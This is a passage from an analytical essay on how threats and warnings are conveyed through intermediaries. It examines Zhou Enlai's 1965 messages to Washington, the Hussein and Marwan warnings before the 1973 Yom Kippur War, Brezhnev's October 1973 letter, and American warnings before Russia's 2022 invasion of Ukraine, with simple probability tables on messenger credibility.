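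| | Zhou to Ayub, 2 April | Zhou to the NLF, 16 May | Chen Yi to the British, 31 May, in the American summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a war | China will not provoke one | China will never launch one | Not mentioned separately |
| Helping Vietnam | China will support Vietnam if asked, even if the war does not reach China | China will go to Vietnam if needed, as it went to Korea | China would apparently not come in unless it was itself attacked |
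| Readiness | China is prepared | The border provinces and the whole country are ready | Not mentioned |
| An American attack on China | War has no boundaries | The war will have no limits | China would go all the way |

The promise to Vietnam is firmest in the version for Vietnamese communists and weakest in the one that reached Washington. Zhou had a motive for this. He had complained to Ayub that the Americans were trying to separate China from Vietnam. If the NLF had learned of a message that only promised not to start a war, it might have suspected a private bargain. But the third version comes from an American summary, so some of the softening may have happened in Washington.

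### Why the first attempt failed

Johnson postponed Ayub's visit. American officials later heard that Ayub had been given a message for them, but they found no evidence that he had clearly delivered it.

Even if the visit had gone ahead, Ayub might have been a weak messenger. Pakistan was an American ally, but Johnson disliked its growing friendship with China. The Friday Times' *Zhou Enlai with the young Bhuttos* quotes the historian Robert McMahon as saying that Johnson, in his first week in office, warned Pakistan's foreign minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, that Zhou's coming visit would cause serious "public relations" problems. Zhou had also told Ayub to pass on the points only if the Americans asked. Zhou told the NLF that he had been sure they would ask, and that Ayub was to present the points as Zhou's own opinions.

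Ayub could have confirmed who had sent the message, but he had little independent evidence of China's readiness to fight. As Zhou himself remarked, Ayub had seen no sign that people in Beijing or Shanghai were preparing for war.

Zhou hoped other Asian friends would also tell Americans about the danger, but he did not want them to mediate. Peking Review (1965) reported that in April China's Foreign Ministry told Britain a special representative would not be welcome to discuss Vietnam. In a circular that August, held in the Wilson Center archive, China complained that Ghana's president, Kwame Nkrumah, "continued to pester" for a visit after Hanoi had turned him down. Zhou thought the conditions for negotiations did not yet exist, and a third country that added a peace plan to his warning could make China look ready to bargain.

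### Chen Yi and the British chargé

Within weeks of rejecting a British envoy, China used Donald Hopson, the British chargé d'affaires already in Beijing, as a messenger. When Hopson paid his first call on Chen Yi on 31 May, Chen talked to him at length about Vietnam.

A few days later, William Bundy told Rusk in *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs* that Chen Yi had obviously meant the conversation for the Americans. Bundy had already told the British that they could let Chen Yi know Washington had received the message, and Hopson was to see Chen Yi again soon.

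This acknowledgement is an important difference from 1950, when nobody in Washington could ask Zhou to explain the central verb in the threat Panikkar carried. Through Hopson, the Chinese could learn that their message had arrived, and either side could have asked a question. Bundy worried only that the conversation would leak, because too many people in the American government knew of it. He had no complaint about Hopson or Britain.

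Bundy could compare Britain with a less reliable intermediary, France. On 18 May Mai Van Bo, Hanoi's representative in Paris, had given the French a message about possible talks. He did not make clear whether the United States had to accept Hanoi's four conditions before talks began. Bundy suspected that the French ambassador in Washington, Hervé Alphand, was telling people that Hanoi had offered talks without preconditions. He thought Hanoi had wanted this "French gloss" because it got credit for flexibility without committing itself to anything. Washington gave a Canadian diplomat, Blair Seaborn, questions to take to Hanoi to find out what the message meant.

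France was promoting its own policy on Vietnam, so Hanoi could leave it to the French to improve its message. Chen Yi's message was simpler to relay, and Britain did not try to turn it into a peace offer.

### The Warsaw talks

The two governments also had their own official channel, the talks their ambassadors had held since 1955, first in Geneva and then in Warsaw. In 1964 the State Department instructed its ambassador there to say that Washington welcomed the talks as an effort to "lessen threat of war".

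Early in 1965, Washington used the Warsaw talks to try to reassure China. Zhou told Ayub on 2 April that the Americans had said there that they had no intention of fighting China. They had told the British the same thing, and the British prime minister had declared himself reassured. Zhou, however, saw these assurances as part of the attempt to isolate Vietnam.

An official message at Warsaw would have committed China more firmly than anything Ayub said, and no intermediary could have altered it. But the ambassadors met only occasionally, by appointment. Their 133rd meeting did not take place until June 1967, and the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1967) records that the Chinese had telephoned to postpone it for a week. A head of state speaking privately with Johnson could also add his own judgment, unlike an ambassador reading from instructions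 in Warsaw. Zhou may have wanted an official message for its authority and also a friend who could be persuasive.

### What Washington heard

Bundy divided Chen Yi's message into three parts, following an analysis by Lindsey Grant, a State Department official. Chen Yi was tough about North Vietnam's resolve, mild about China's own entry into the war, and tough about how far China would go if it did enter. Bundy wrote that the substance was "nothing new". He was most interested that China had been so forthcoming, which suggested it wanted a channel to Washington.

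American analysts had worked out much of the same position from public statements. On 9 June the CIA analyst Arthur Cohen (1965) wrote in *The Sino-Vietnamese Effort to Limit American Actions in the Vietnam War* that Chinese ground troops would definitely enter if American forces crossed the 17th parallel in large numbers and the North Vietnamese could not cope and asked for help.

Cohen's account is more alarming than Bundy's. It implies that the Americans could not invade North Vietnam without fighting China, whereas in Bundy's version China would fight only if it were attacked itself. Bundy does not seem to have relied on this milder version. In August, The Press' *U.S. Aims in Vietnam* (1965) reported an interview in which he doubted that China would enter the war soon, but said that the possibilities "might become very great" if the United States tried to overthrow the government in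 Hanoi.

Chen Yi's message was more useful on air strikes against China. Cohen found Beijing's public position on such strikes equivocal. China had said it would certainly counterattack if attacked, but not whether it would answer bombing with ground troops or only in the air. Zhou addressed this uncertainty in his fourth sentence, telling the NLF that the Americans could fight an air war but China could fight a ground war. If Chen Yi made the point as clearly to Hopson, Bundy was wrong to find nothing new in the message.

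Cohen also explained why earlier Chinese warnings had been weak. In November 1961 Beijing told the Indian government that it reserved the right to take "direct action" for its own security, without saying what action. In January 1964 a North Vietnamese journal wrote that an American invasion would have to cope with China as well, but the Chinese left this passage out when they reprinted the article. Cohen thought they feared that appearing ready to march into Vietnam would provoke American air strikes on China. In Trager's model, too, a convincing threat may lead the other side to strike first. The vagueness protected China, but the warnings did not stop Washington from setting up a military command in the South in 1962 or bombing the North in 1964.

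### Ground war and bombing near the border

Washington had told the Chinese before 2 April that it did not intend to fight them, so it had decided not to attack China at least two months before Chen Yi spoke to Hopson on 31 May. If the message through Hopson contributed to American restraint, that restraint should have increased after the conversation.

American policy on bombing near the border moved the other way. George Ball's *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson*, written in January 1966 during a pause in the bombing of the North, argued against resuming it. An attached chart showed that the raids had come closer and closer to China over eleven months. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for permission to pursue enemy aircraft into Chinese airspace. Ball predicted that sustained bombing would probably lead to war with China in six to nine months.

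Ball's memorandum is good evidence of which warnings mattered, because he had every reason to cite anything that would frighten the president. Yet he never mentioned the messages sent through Ayub and Hopson, and he cited Chen Yi only for a remark about China's next Five-Year Plan. He wrote that China would come in beyond some threshold, and that nobody knew where it was "even within wide margins of error". He relied on Korea, China's military preparations and intelligence estimates, and ended with MacArthur's assurance to Truman at Wake Island. He may have left out the Hopson message because it was so closely held, but Johnson was entitled to see it. The message would also have helped only part of Ball's case, because it supported his fear of attacking bases in China but its apparent mildness about Vietnam undercut his claim that destroying the North's industry would bring China in.

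Johnson told Ball on 26 January that he had read the memorandum, and resumed the bombing five days later. American aircraft attacked the North's oil stores that summer and its power stations and airfields in 1967, all of which Ball had listed as dangerous targets. China sent engineers and anti-aircraft troops to the North but did not go to war with the United States. Chen Yi's message, as Bundy read it, was therefore a better guide to Chinese behaviour than Ball's analogy with Korea.

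The Americans never invaded the North, so nobody knows whether China would have fought there. HistoryNet presents a dissenting case that a limited invasion in 1965 was a missed opportunity. General Vo Nguyen Giap, the North's leading commander, urged his subordinates not to provoke an invasion. By this account, he expected the North to fight alone because it would not put its forces under Chinese control. This is better evidence of Vietnamese fears than of Chinese intentions. Zhou had told the NLF that China would come if Vietnam needed it, though he had an obvious reason to sound loyal to an ally.

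In public, Beijing still said precisely what it would do if China were attacked but was vague about what it would do for Vietnam. The State Department's *Telegram From the Consulate General at Hong Kong to the Department* noted that in his speech of 20 December 1965, Zhou forecast a blockade and the bombing of Hanoi without saying whether or how China would respond. The Harvard Crimson's *China Says Rusk Wants Big War* reported that in a broadcast the following February, China promised to fight if the war reached the mainland but did not promise to send troops to Vietnam.

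### Whether Korea had already made China believable

The memory of 1950 explains more of the American caution than the new channel does. *Washington Deterred* quotes a description of the retreat after China's attack as the greatest in American military history. Officials who remembered it no longer assumed that China would stay out just because intervening looked irrational. Ball warned Johnson not to count on the Chinese to think like Americans, the mistake Acheson had made in 1950.

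Ayub also thought that the Americans had already learned the lesson. When Zhou complained that they dismissed Chinese statements as lip service, he replied that Washington seemed to have no doubt that China would send troops if the pressure continued, but doubted whether the Soviet Union would help. Ayub was speaking to a Chinese host, but an American intelligence estimate of 28 April, which Ball quoted, supports him. Its drafters judged that if the Americans bombed China's bases, a major Chinese military response was somewhat more likely than an attempt to break off the fighting. They wrote this more than a month before Chen Yi spoke to Hopson.

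Sartori's theory of honest reputations fits this episode well. China had warned truthfully in 1950 and then acted, and Zhou was now drawing on that record. In this theory the reputation belongs to the sender, so the messenger need not be admired. Cohen, however, denied that analogies with earlier clashes strengthened a threat. He looked for a precise commitment to act and for signs that China had left itself no way to back down. The memory of Korea could show that China was capable of fighting a stronger power for a neighbour, but not which American act would make it do so again.

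Other things had changed since 1950 besides the channel and the memory. The two communist governments were now quarrelling openly, so American officials could no longer assume, as most had in 1950, that Moscow controlled Beijing. Zhou told Ayub that China expected no Soviet help. His request had changed too. In 1950 he wanted the Americans to halt a victorious army, while in 1965 the clearest part of his message asked them not to attack China, which they did not want to do anyway. A government can heed a warning like this even if it thinks the threat is unlikely to be real.

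The private messages may have mattered more as reassurance. *Sino-American Relations and the Vietnam War, 1964–66* argues that both governments feared a war with each other and reached a tacit understanding that limited their involvement, using subtle public signals and quite possibly confidential messages. In one such exchange, Chen Yi spoke with Hopson and Bundy acknowledged the message. Each side learned that the other had understood the limit on attacking China, even if neither had been planning to cross it.

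### The arithmetic of several messengers

Zhou evidently thought it worth sending the same message more than once. Suppose an American official gives a Chinese threat a 20% chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 4. Each messenger is as weak as the distrusted source in the earlier example, so each report multiplies the odds by 1.5. If four such messengers are independent, the odds become

1/4 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.27

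or about 56%. Four poor messengers together could persuade a government that none of them could persuade alone.

But this holds only if each messenger has separate evidence that China will fight. If all four are repeating what Zhou told them, their reports are mainly evidence that Zhou said it. Suppose China would send the warning 90% of the time if it meant to fight and 60% of the time if it were bluffing. Suppose also that each messenger reports the warning 90% of the time if Zhou sent it and 30% of the time, through error or invention, if he did not.

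| Messengers who report the warning | Belief if each has separate evidence | Belief if all repeat Zhou |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| One | 27% | 24% |
| Two | 36% | 26% |
| Three | 46% | 27% |
| Four | 56% | 27% |

In the right-hand column, the official's belief cannot exceed 27.3%, however many messengers arrive. That is the level it would reach if he had heard Zhou in person. Repetition removes his doubt about whether the messengers have distorted the warning, but he is still as unsure as before whether Zhou is bluffing.

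Bundy reasoned in much this way. Because Chen Yi was repeating a message that China had supposedly already sent through Ayub, Bundy concluded that Beijing wanted to communicate, not that it had become more likely to fight. Repetition might still help distinguish a bluff from a real threat if it made bluffing riskier, for example because more governments would remember a threat that China failed to carry out. A foreign minister speaking to an accredited diplomat also risks more of his country's reputation than a premier who asks a friendly president to pass on a few sentences.

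Washington could learn more about whether China was bluffing from Chinese military preparations. In mid-1964 China had almost none of its more advanced fighters, the MiG-19s and MiG-21s, in the south of the country. By January 1966, according to Ball, it had moved more than half of its 230 or so MiG-19s there, was building or improving half a dozen large airfields, and had sent army engineers into North Vietnam.

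## The Middle East, 1973: warnings from a king, an agent and a superpower

Zhou's messengers in 1965 had little to pass on except his word. In 1973, two people with evidence of their own told Israel that a war was coming. King Hussein of Jordan had just talked with the presidents of Egypt and Syria, and Ashraf Marwan, an aide to the Egyptian president, sold secrets to Israel. Both gave alerts, since neither was threatening to attack. Near the end of the war, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent President Richard Nixon a threat.

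Israel had captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967. The two countries attacked to win them back on 6 October 1973, which was Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Israel had only begun to call up its reserves that morning. Its Military Intelligence, under Major General Eli Zeira, had judged an attack unlikely. Zeira's analysts assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft and missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis call this "the concept". According to the CIA (2012), another assumption behind the failure was that Arabs were poorly suited to modern warfare and could not fool analysts well enough to achieve surprise.

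### Hussein's third warning

Israel and Jordan had no diplomatic relations, but their leaders met often in secret. Shemesh, in *Neighbors not a love story*, counts six meetings between Hussein and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, from March 1972 to September 1973.

Meron Medzini, who ran Israel's Government Press Office at the time, describes Hussein's warnings in the Middle East Institute New Delhi's *Revisiting the Hussein Warning to Golda Meir*. At the end of April 1973 Hussein told Meir that Arab troop movements made war inevitable. On 9 May he warned her again, adding that he expected the Arabs to lose badly. From 10 to 12 September he met Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Hafez al-Assad of Syria in Cairo. They told him that they would no longer accept the status quo and that war was inevitable, and asked if he would join them.

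Hussein met Meir again on the evening of 25 September, at a guest house north of Tel Aviv that belonged to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Senior military intelligence officers listened in. Hussein told her what Sadat and Assad had said in Cairo. He also said that a highly sensitive source in Syria had reported the Syrian army and air force on full war alert and ready to attack. He was not sure how to interpret this, but said it had to be taken as fact. When Meir asked whether Syria would attack without Egypt, he said he thought the two would cooperate fully, but he gave no date for an attack.

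Meir telephoned her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, during the meeting. Dayan shared her concern and said he would go north the next day to strengthen the defences there, but the leaders of Military Intelligence were not impressed.

Their indifference is easier to understand if we separate what Hussein said about Syria from what he said about Egypt. His news of military preparations concerned Syria, and Israel already had reports from several sources of troops massing on both fronts. The analysts could also explain a Syrian alert as a reaction to 13 September, when Israeli fighters shot down 11 Syrian jets. Egypt mattered most to their assessment, but Hussein could only repeat what Sadat had told him, which included no date, and give his own opinion that Egypt would join a Syrian attack. He had also called war inevitable in the spring, and none had followed. An analyst could believe everything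 he said about Syria and still expect no war, because according to the concept, Syria would not fight alone.

Hussein's standing in Israel was mixed. In 1965 he had given Meir his word of honour that American tanks supplied to Jordan would not cross the Jordan River in a war, but in 1967 they did. He and Meir had since come to like each other, and in 1970 Israel had mobilised troops to help save his throne. But he had strong reasons to want to prevent a war. He dreaded being dragged into it, and he feared that Israel would use it to drive West Bank Palestinians into Jordan. He also disagreed with Israel about the future of the West Bank and Jerusalem, which Israel Hayom's *When the king warned Golda* gives as the reason for the talks. A suspicious listener might have thought he was using the danger of war to make Israel bargain.

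Kydd's reasoning about mediators who want only peace suggests that Hussein would have warned of war whether or not one was coming. But other Arabs would have called him a traitor if they had learned what he said, so he was unlikely to have made the trip without real cause for alarm. Even if the analysts thought he was perfectly honest, the concept explains their reaction well enough.

Dayan accepted Military Intelligence's view that there was no danger of war, though he eventually agreed to put the army on high alert, according to the Center for Israel Education (2014). Israel called up no reservists before 6 October.

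### Marwan and the false alarms

Marwan had much better access to Egyptian plans than Hussein did. He had married a daughter of Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's president until 1970, and became a close aide to Nasser's successor, Sadat. He offered his services to Israel in 1969, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Revealing the source*, or in late 1970, according to History News Network. Over the next few years he sold documents from the top of Egypt's government and army to the Mossad. Saudi Arabia also trusted him, and Brookings' *How Israel ignored its most valuable spy* takes his presence at a crucial summit in August 1973 as a sign of that trust.

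He also predicted attacks that did not come. In *Angel of Deception*, a critical investigation of his career, Bergman and Robovitz write that from the beginning of 1973 he flooded the Mossad with reports of imminent war, sometimes giving an exact date.

Israel took the warnings of that spring seriously. Besides Hussein's warning, Medzini mentions one from Arnaud de Borchgrave, an American reporter for Newsweek. The army went on an expensive alert called Blue-White. Zeira thought war was very unlikely in the spring or early summer, and none broke out then. His reputation rose, while those who had raised the alarm looked too easily alarmed.

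But the warnings may have been accurate. According to Medzini, Sadat and Assad postponed the war partly because they hoped for results from a Nixon-Brezhnev summit and partly because of the Israeli alert. A government that heeds a warning may lead the enemy to call off an attack, and it then cannot easily tell whether the attack was ever planned.

The example in the first section can show how much this hurts a source. There, a trusted source gave a false warning 10% of the time and a distrusted one 60% of the time. Both reported 90% of real threats, and a threat was real 20% of the time. Suppose an official thinks his source is equally likely to be either kind. He hears a warning from it, his government mobilises, and nothing happens.

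| What the official assumes | His belief that the source is the trustworthy kind |
|---|---|
| Before the warning | 50% |
| After it, if he takes the quiet as proof that no attack was planned | 14% |
| After it, if he thinks mobilising stops half of all planned attacks | 23% |

Even an official who correctly allows for deterrence trusts the source less than half as much as before. An enemy can exploit this by repeatedly preparing to attack and then standing down. The Israeli journalist Yossi Melman made this point about Egypt's repeated military exercises before the war, in a talk described in Stanford CDDRL's *Yossi Melman on Israeli Intelligence* (2026).

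### The warning of 5 October

On the night of 4 October Marwan contacted his Mossad handler, known as Dubi, and asked for an urgent meeting about "chemicals", their code word for war. Ynetnews' *Tales of an angel* reports that Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, then flew to London to see him. Dubi had sent an urgent telegram about the danger to Zamir's aide, but Lappin's *Declassified Yom Kippur war papers reveal failures* reports that the Mossad failed to pass the warning on. Israel thus lost about a day when it could have started to mobilise.

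Marwan told Zamir on 5 October that Egypt and Syria would attack together the next day, towards evening. According to Zamir's telegram, which the Israel State Archives have translated, almost the whole Egyptian army was by then in the canal zone. Meir's military secretary woke her with the news at 3:50 a.m. on 6 October. The Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* notes that Marwan put the chance of an attack at 99%, leaving 1% in case Sadat changed his mind.

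Meir's cabinet believed the warning that morning, but not only because it came from Marwan. The minutes described in The Algemeiner's *Israel Knew of Imminent Attack Before Yom Kippur War, Did Not Strike* (2021) show that Israel had at first dismissed the information but now thought it was true, particularly because Soviet advisers were leaving Egypt. Dayan called their departure a "red light". It was what Jervis called an index, since Moscow was presumably trying to get its people out of danger rather than send Israel a message.

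Several ministers and commanders wanted to strike the enemy's air bases and missile sites first. Meir found the idea appealing but thought the world would not accept it. According to The Times of Israel's *Mossad head warned*, Zamir had suggested that Israel might instead avert the war by publicising the plan of attack, to show Egypt and Syria that they had lost the element of surprise.

Israel began calling up reservists, but the attack came at 2 p.m., several hours earlier than Marwan had said. Berg writes in *The Forgotten History of the Yom Kippur War* that the government did not have time to complete the mobilisation.

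### Whether Marwan was a double agent

Zeira lost his post after an official inquiry into the failure. Smith's *Uri Bar-Joseph on the Egyptian Spy Who Saved Israel* relates that Zeira's 1993 memoir started the argument that Israel's best source had really been working for Egypt. The second edition, in 2004, named Marwan as that source. The historian Ahron Bregman, who had already exposed Marwan, agrees with Zeira, and in The Jewish Chronicle's *Double talk in the Yom Kippur War* he calls Marwan the jewel in the crown of Egypt's deception plan. Marwan died in 2007 after falling from his London flat, and the police never established why he fell.

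The Israeli scholar Uri Bar-Joseph considers the double-agent arguments groundless. In *A Question of Loyalty* he concludes that Marwan was a genuine spy for Israel and the best source the Mossad had ever had. A reviewer for the CIA found Bar-Joseph's later book convincing.

Bergman and Robovitz revived the opposite view in the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth in September 2025, using unpublished intelligence files. Their most damaging evidence is a report Marwan made about a month before the war, just after he had helped Israel stop an attack that would have killed hundreds of Israelis. He told Israel that Sadat and Assad had agreed to postpone the war until the end of the year, and that Sadat would probably not attack at all.

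Most of the facts fit either theory.

| What Marwan did | If Egypt controlled him | If he was a genuine spy |
|---|---|---|
| Gave earlier dates on which no attack came | He was wearing out Israel's patience | Sadat kept changing his plans |
| Reported in September that the war would wait | He was hiding the real plan | He had been misinformed, or Sadat had not yet decided |
| Gave the date less than a day before the attack | He was protecting his cover at little cost to Egypt | He learned the date late |
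| Said that the attack would come towards evening | He was costing Israel several more hours | He did not know the exact hour |

The dispute depends heavily on when Marwan learned the date. Ynetnews' *Egypt praises 1973 Yom Kippur war spy after Israeli report* reports that the 2025 investigation found that, from late August, Marwan attended meetings where Sadat and Assad chose 6 October. According to Zamir's telegram, Sadat made the decision on 25 September and told nobody the date. If the telegram is right, Marwan could not have revealed the date in August. But the telegram records what Marwan told Zamir, so it cannot clear him.

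The strongest evidence that Marwan was genuine is his final warning. It led Israel's cabinet to seriously discuss bombing Egyptian and Syrian bases, and Egypt would have been taking a great risk with its own offensive if it had sent the warning merely to protect an agent's reputation. The September report is harder to explain if he was as well informed and loyal as Bar-Joseph believes. He may also have been loyal to nobody in particular. Brookings thinks Saudi intelligence probably paid him even more than the Mossad did, and a man with several patrons might have told each only part of what he knew.

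The people arguing about Marwan have had their own interests in the answer. If Egypt had planted him, Zeira's failure would look more excusable and the Mossad's would look worse. In September 2023, the Mossad used its own book about the war to release transcripts of Marwan's warnings and a photograph of him with Dubi. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israeli Mossad Reveals Documents to Justify Failures of October War* quoted Israeli observers who called the book an attempt to praise the agency. The Mossad dismissed the 2025 investigation as baseless, while Egypt Today's *Israeli media says Ashraf Marwan was 'spearhead of Egyptian deception'* (2025) treated the investigation as Israel's apparent acceptance of the Egyptian version.

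The releases clarify what Marwan told Israel and when, but not whom he was serving. Egyptian files might settle that, but Quandt (2023), who handled the Middle East on Nixon's National Security Council staff during the war, notes that Arab records are far less complete than American and Israeli ones.

### Brezhnev's letter

By the third week of October Israel had recovered and crossed the Suez Canal. The United Nations Security Council called for a ceasefire on 22 October, but Israeli forces kept advancing and trapped Egypt's Third Army. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that Nixon's secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, had given Israel something close to permission to violate the ceasefire.

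Brezhnev sent his first protest by the hotline set up after the Cuban crisis. The notes to *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* record that his message of 23 October arrived at 12:36 p.m. Nixon answered 34 minutes later that he understood the Egyptians had broken the ceasefire, but promised to insist that Israel respect it.

The fighting went on, and at 10 p.m. on 24 October Washington received a sharper letter. In *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, Brezhnev proposed that the two countries urgently send troops to Egypt together to enforce the ceasefire. If Nixon could not agree, he wrote, Moscow would have "urgently to consider the question of taking appropriate steps unilaterally". Strictly speaking, Brezhnev threatened only to consider acting, and he did not specify the steps. He spent the rest of the letter praising cooperation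 between the two powers.

The Americans took the letter as a threat to send troops. Nixon later called it perhaps the most serious threat to Soviet-American relations since the Cuban missile crisis. At the time, he was fighting for his presidency in the Watergate scandal. Twenty minutes after the letter arrived, Kissinger told Alexander Haig, Nixon's chief of staff, by telephone that the Soviets saw "a cripple facing impeachment" and would not have challenged a functioning president. The Nixon Foundation (2014) gives a similar account of the administration's thinking and adds that officials believed Moscow was trying to restore its weakening influence with the Arab states.

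That night senior officials raised the alert level of American forces, including nuclear forces, to DEFCON 3, two steps below the highest. Nixon wrote in his memoirs that words were not making the point and that he wanted action. Russia Matters mentions reports that he was indisposed when the letter arrived and that Kissinger called the meeting.

The letter was also not the only cause of the alert. In *Newly Declassified Documents Show Why the U.S. and the Soviets Came Close*, Radchenko also cites intelligence reports of a Soviet ship carrying nuclear cargo. He used newly translated Soviet documents to argue that Moscow's behaviour was "simply a case of bad crisis management", not the attempt to undermine American influence that Washington long believed it to be.

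Moscow misread the alert in turn. According to a report in the Wilson Center archive, the Soviet embassy thought the Americans had invented a Soviet threat and used the alert to distract attention from Israel's conduct and from Watergate. Kissinger thought Watergate had tempted the Soviets to make a threat.

Brezhnev's reply of 25 October, which Dobrynin preserved in *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger*, again complained about Israel. He wrote that Israeli aircraft were bombing the Egyptian city of Ismailia when Moscow received Nixon's assurance that the fighting had stopped. The Soviet Union never sent the troops. Some Americans credited the alert for this, but if Radchenko is right about Soviet intentions, there may have been little to deter.

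### Rank, access and the Israeli assumption

Because of Brezhnev's rank, Washington considered his letter within minutes and did not doubt that he could carry out a threat. His rank did not guarantee that the Americans understood him, and it may have made misunderstanding more likely, because officials tend to look for a hidden meaning in every phrase from a superpower's leader. The Americans also had a reason to resist whatever he meant, since they did not want Soviet troops in Egypt.

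Meir's government did less after hearing Hussein, a head of state, than after hearing Marwan, a paid spy, so rank did not decide how Israel treated its two informants either. Marwan's access to Sadat partly explains the difference, but so does what he said. He gave a date, and he spoke about Egypt from inside its government. A dated warning is also much less disruptive to heed. Marwan's warning meant Israel needed its reservists that day, while acting on Hussein's would have meant keeping them away from their jobs for an unknown number of weeks, shortly before an election and a few months after the expensive Blue-White alert.

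The two warnings also came ten days apart. By 6 October the Egyptian army had moved up to the canal and the Soviet advisers were leaving, so the cabinet might have believed Hussein too if he had come that morning.

Marwan may also have contributed to the Israeli assumption that made Hussein's warning easy to dismiss. An essay on the Israeli site ICGS treats him as an Egyptian agent and argues that this assumption took shape through his deception. But he could have had the same effect by reporting honestly. If Sadat had once insisted on getting better weapons before going to war, a report from Marwan saying so would have been accurate until Sadat decided to fight without them.

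## Ukraine, 2021–2022: American warnings and the memory of Iraq

American intelligence agencies discovered Russia's plans to invade Ukraine in the autumn of 2021, about four months before the attack, whereas Israel's best source had given it less than a day's notice in 1973. The United States used the time to warn three audiences. It threatened Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, with sanctions, and it alerted Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and its European allies, whose help it needed to make the sanctions hurt. All three warnings drew on the same intelligence, but the audiences reacted very differently.

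Russia had annexed Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and had since supported separatists in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. The Intercept (2022) reports that American agencies saw Russian troops massing near the border in April 2021. Most soon returned to their bases, but some troops and equipment stayed, which made it easier to mobilise again quickly. American analysts could easily watch the build-up but found it much harder to tell what Putin intended. He launched a full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022.

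### Burns in Moscow

President Joe Biden sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow in early November 2021. Burns had been a diplomat for more than three decades and had served as ambassador to Russia. According to The Cipher Brief, he and the ambassador at the time, John Sullivan, told Putin's security adviser, Nikolai Patrushev, that Washington knew of the invasion plans and that the West would respond with severe consequences. Putin was in Sochi, so Burns spoke to him over a secure Kremlin telephone. RealClearHistory's *How West Botched Putin's March to War in Ukraine* (2022) recounts that Putin did not try to deny the charge, but calmly listed his grievances against the United States and said that Ukraine was not a real country. According to The Moscow Times' *Putin, CIA Chief Discuss ‘Regional Conflicts’* (2021), the Kremlin said publicly only that the two men had discussed regional conflicts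 and the crisis in relations.

Few of the earlier warnings had such a good channel. Burns spoke for the president directly to Putin, who would make the decision, so no intermediary could garble the message. The warning also seems to have come in time. Burns (2022), in *The Role of Intelligence at a Transformational Moment*, said that Putin did not yet appear to have made an irreversible decision but was "defiantly leaning in that direction". Burns (2023), in *A World Transformed and the Role of Intelligence*, added that Putin and his advisers were unmoved by how clearly Washington understood their plans. Both accounts are one American official's recollections, given after the war had begun.

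If Burns is right, Putin received and understood the warning, and had no reason to doubt that the Americans knew what he was planning. But he may not have believed that the punishment would hurt much. Burns thought Putin expected a quick, easy victory against little effective resistance, and saw European governments as distracted and risk-averse. Putin also seemed to think that Russia's foreign currency reserves would protect it from sanctions.

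The European governments were the weak point, because the United States could not impose joint sanctions without them. HCSS, a Dutch research institute, finds that diplomatic compromise and vague language often weaken multilateral warnings. Michaels (2024), in *Caught off guard?*, cites experts who saw this problem in January 2022. Sławomir Sierakowski complained that Washington and Berlin were signalling that a small invasion would bring only limited sanctions. Liana Fix and Michael Kimmage wrote that Europe and the United States had already shown they would not fight for Ukraine. A more united threat might have impressed Putin more. But Burns also says that Putin considered control of Ukraine essential to Russia's future as a great power and thought his chance was slipping away, and a leader who believes this will accept heavy losses.

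### Britain, France and Germany

On 3 December 2021 the Washington Post reported, using American intelligence, that Russia was planning an offensive early in 2022 with up to 175,000 troops. The American government also briefed its allies privately. Over the following weeks it declassified more intelligence, partly to expose in advance any incident that Russia might stage as a pretext for war.

Britain largely accepted the warning and sent Ukraine anti-tank weapons before the invasion. It had its own evidence: Russian units sent to Belarus for a large exercise in September had stayed there, with big stocks of ammunition. Estonia's foreign intelligence service similarly judged that Russian forces would be ready for a full-scale operation from the second half of February.

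French military intelligence had also followed the build-up closely but expected a different outcome. General Thierry Burkhard, France's chief of defence staff, later explained that his services thought conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that the Russians had other options. The services changed their minds only on the evening before the invasion, when allies sent more intelligence. In Germany, Bruno Kahl, head of the foreign intelligence service (BND), said in late January that Russia was prepared to attack but had not yet decided to. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had also said in December that Putin had not decided. The two governments therefore agreed on much of the evidence but disagreed about what Putin would probably do.

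The Russian force looked too small to occupy Ukraine, which supported the sceptics. By a common military rule of thumb, holding hostile territory takes about 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants, or 800,000 for Ukraine's population of some 40 million. Russia had assembled less than a quarter of that number. American officials also told reporters that Russia might struggle to sustain an occupation, but they expected an invasion anyway because they had detailed intelligence about what Russia's leaders were planning. Allies could check the satellite pictures themselves, but they had to take the intelligence about Russia's plans, the most important part of the warning, on trust because Washington was protecting its sources.

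The United States had asked for similar trust before it invaded Iraq in 2003. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. Part of his case came from "Curveball", an Iraqi informant for Germany's BND. The BND had told the CIA that it could not verify his claims. France and Germany had opposed the war. In February 2022, a State Department spokesman said, without offering evidence, that Russia was preparing a fake video as a pretext for war. A reporter replied that he remembered the claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

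It is harder to show that Iraq determined how Paris and Berlin reacted. All four German policymakers whom Michaels interviewed had believed that the severe consequences for Russia would deter it from openly invading. One also said that officials were somewhat sceptical of the disclosed American and British assessments because they did not know the sources. That complaint was about undisclosed sources rather than Iraq, though Iraq gave German officials a good reason to want to see them. Britain is also a problem for the Iraq explanation, because its government had made the same false claims in 2003 and so had as much reason for caution. But in 2021 it had its own intelligence to compare with the American reports.

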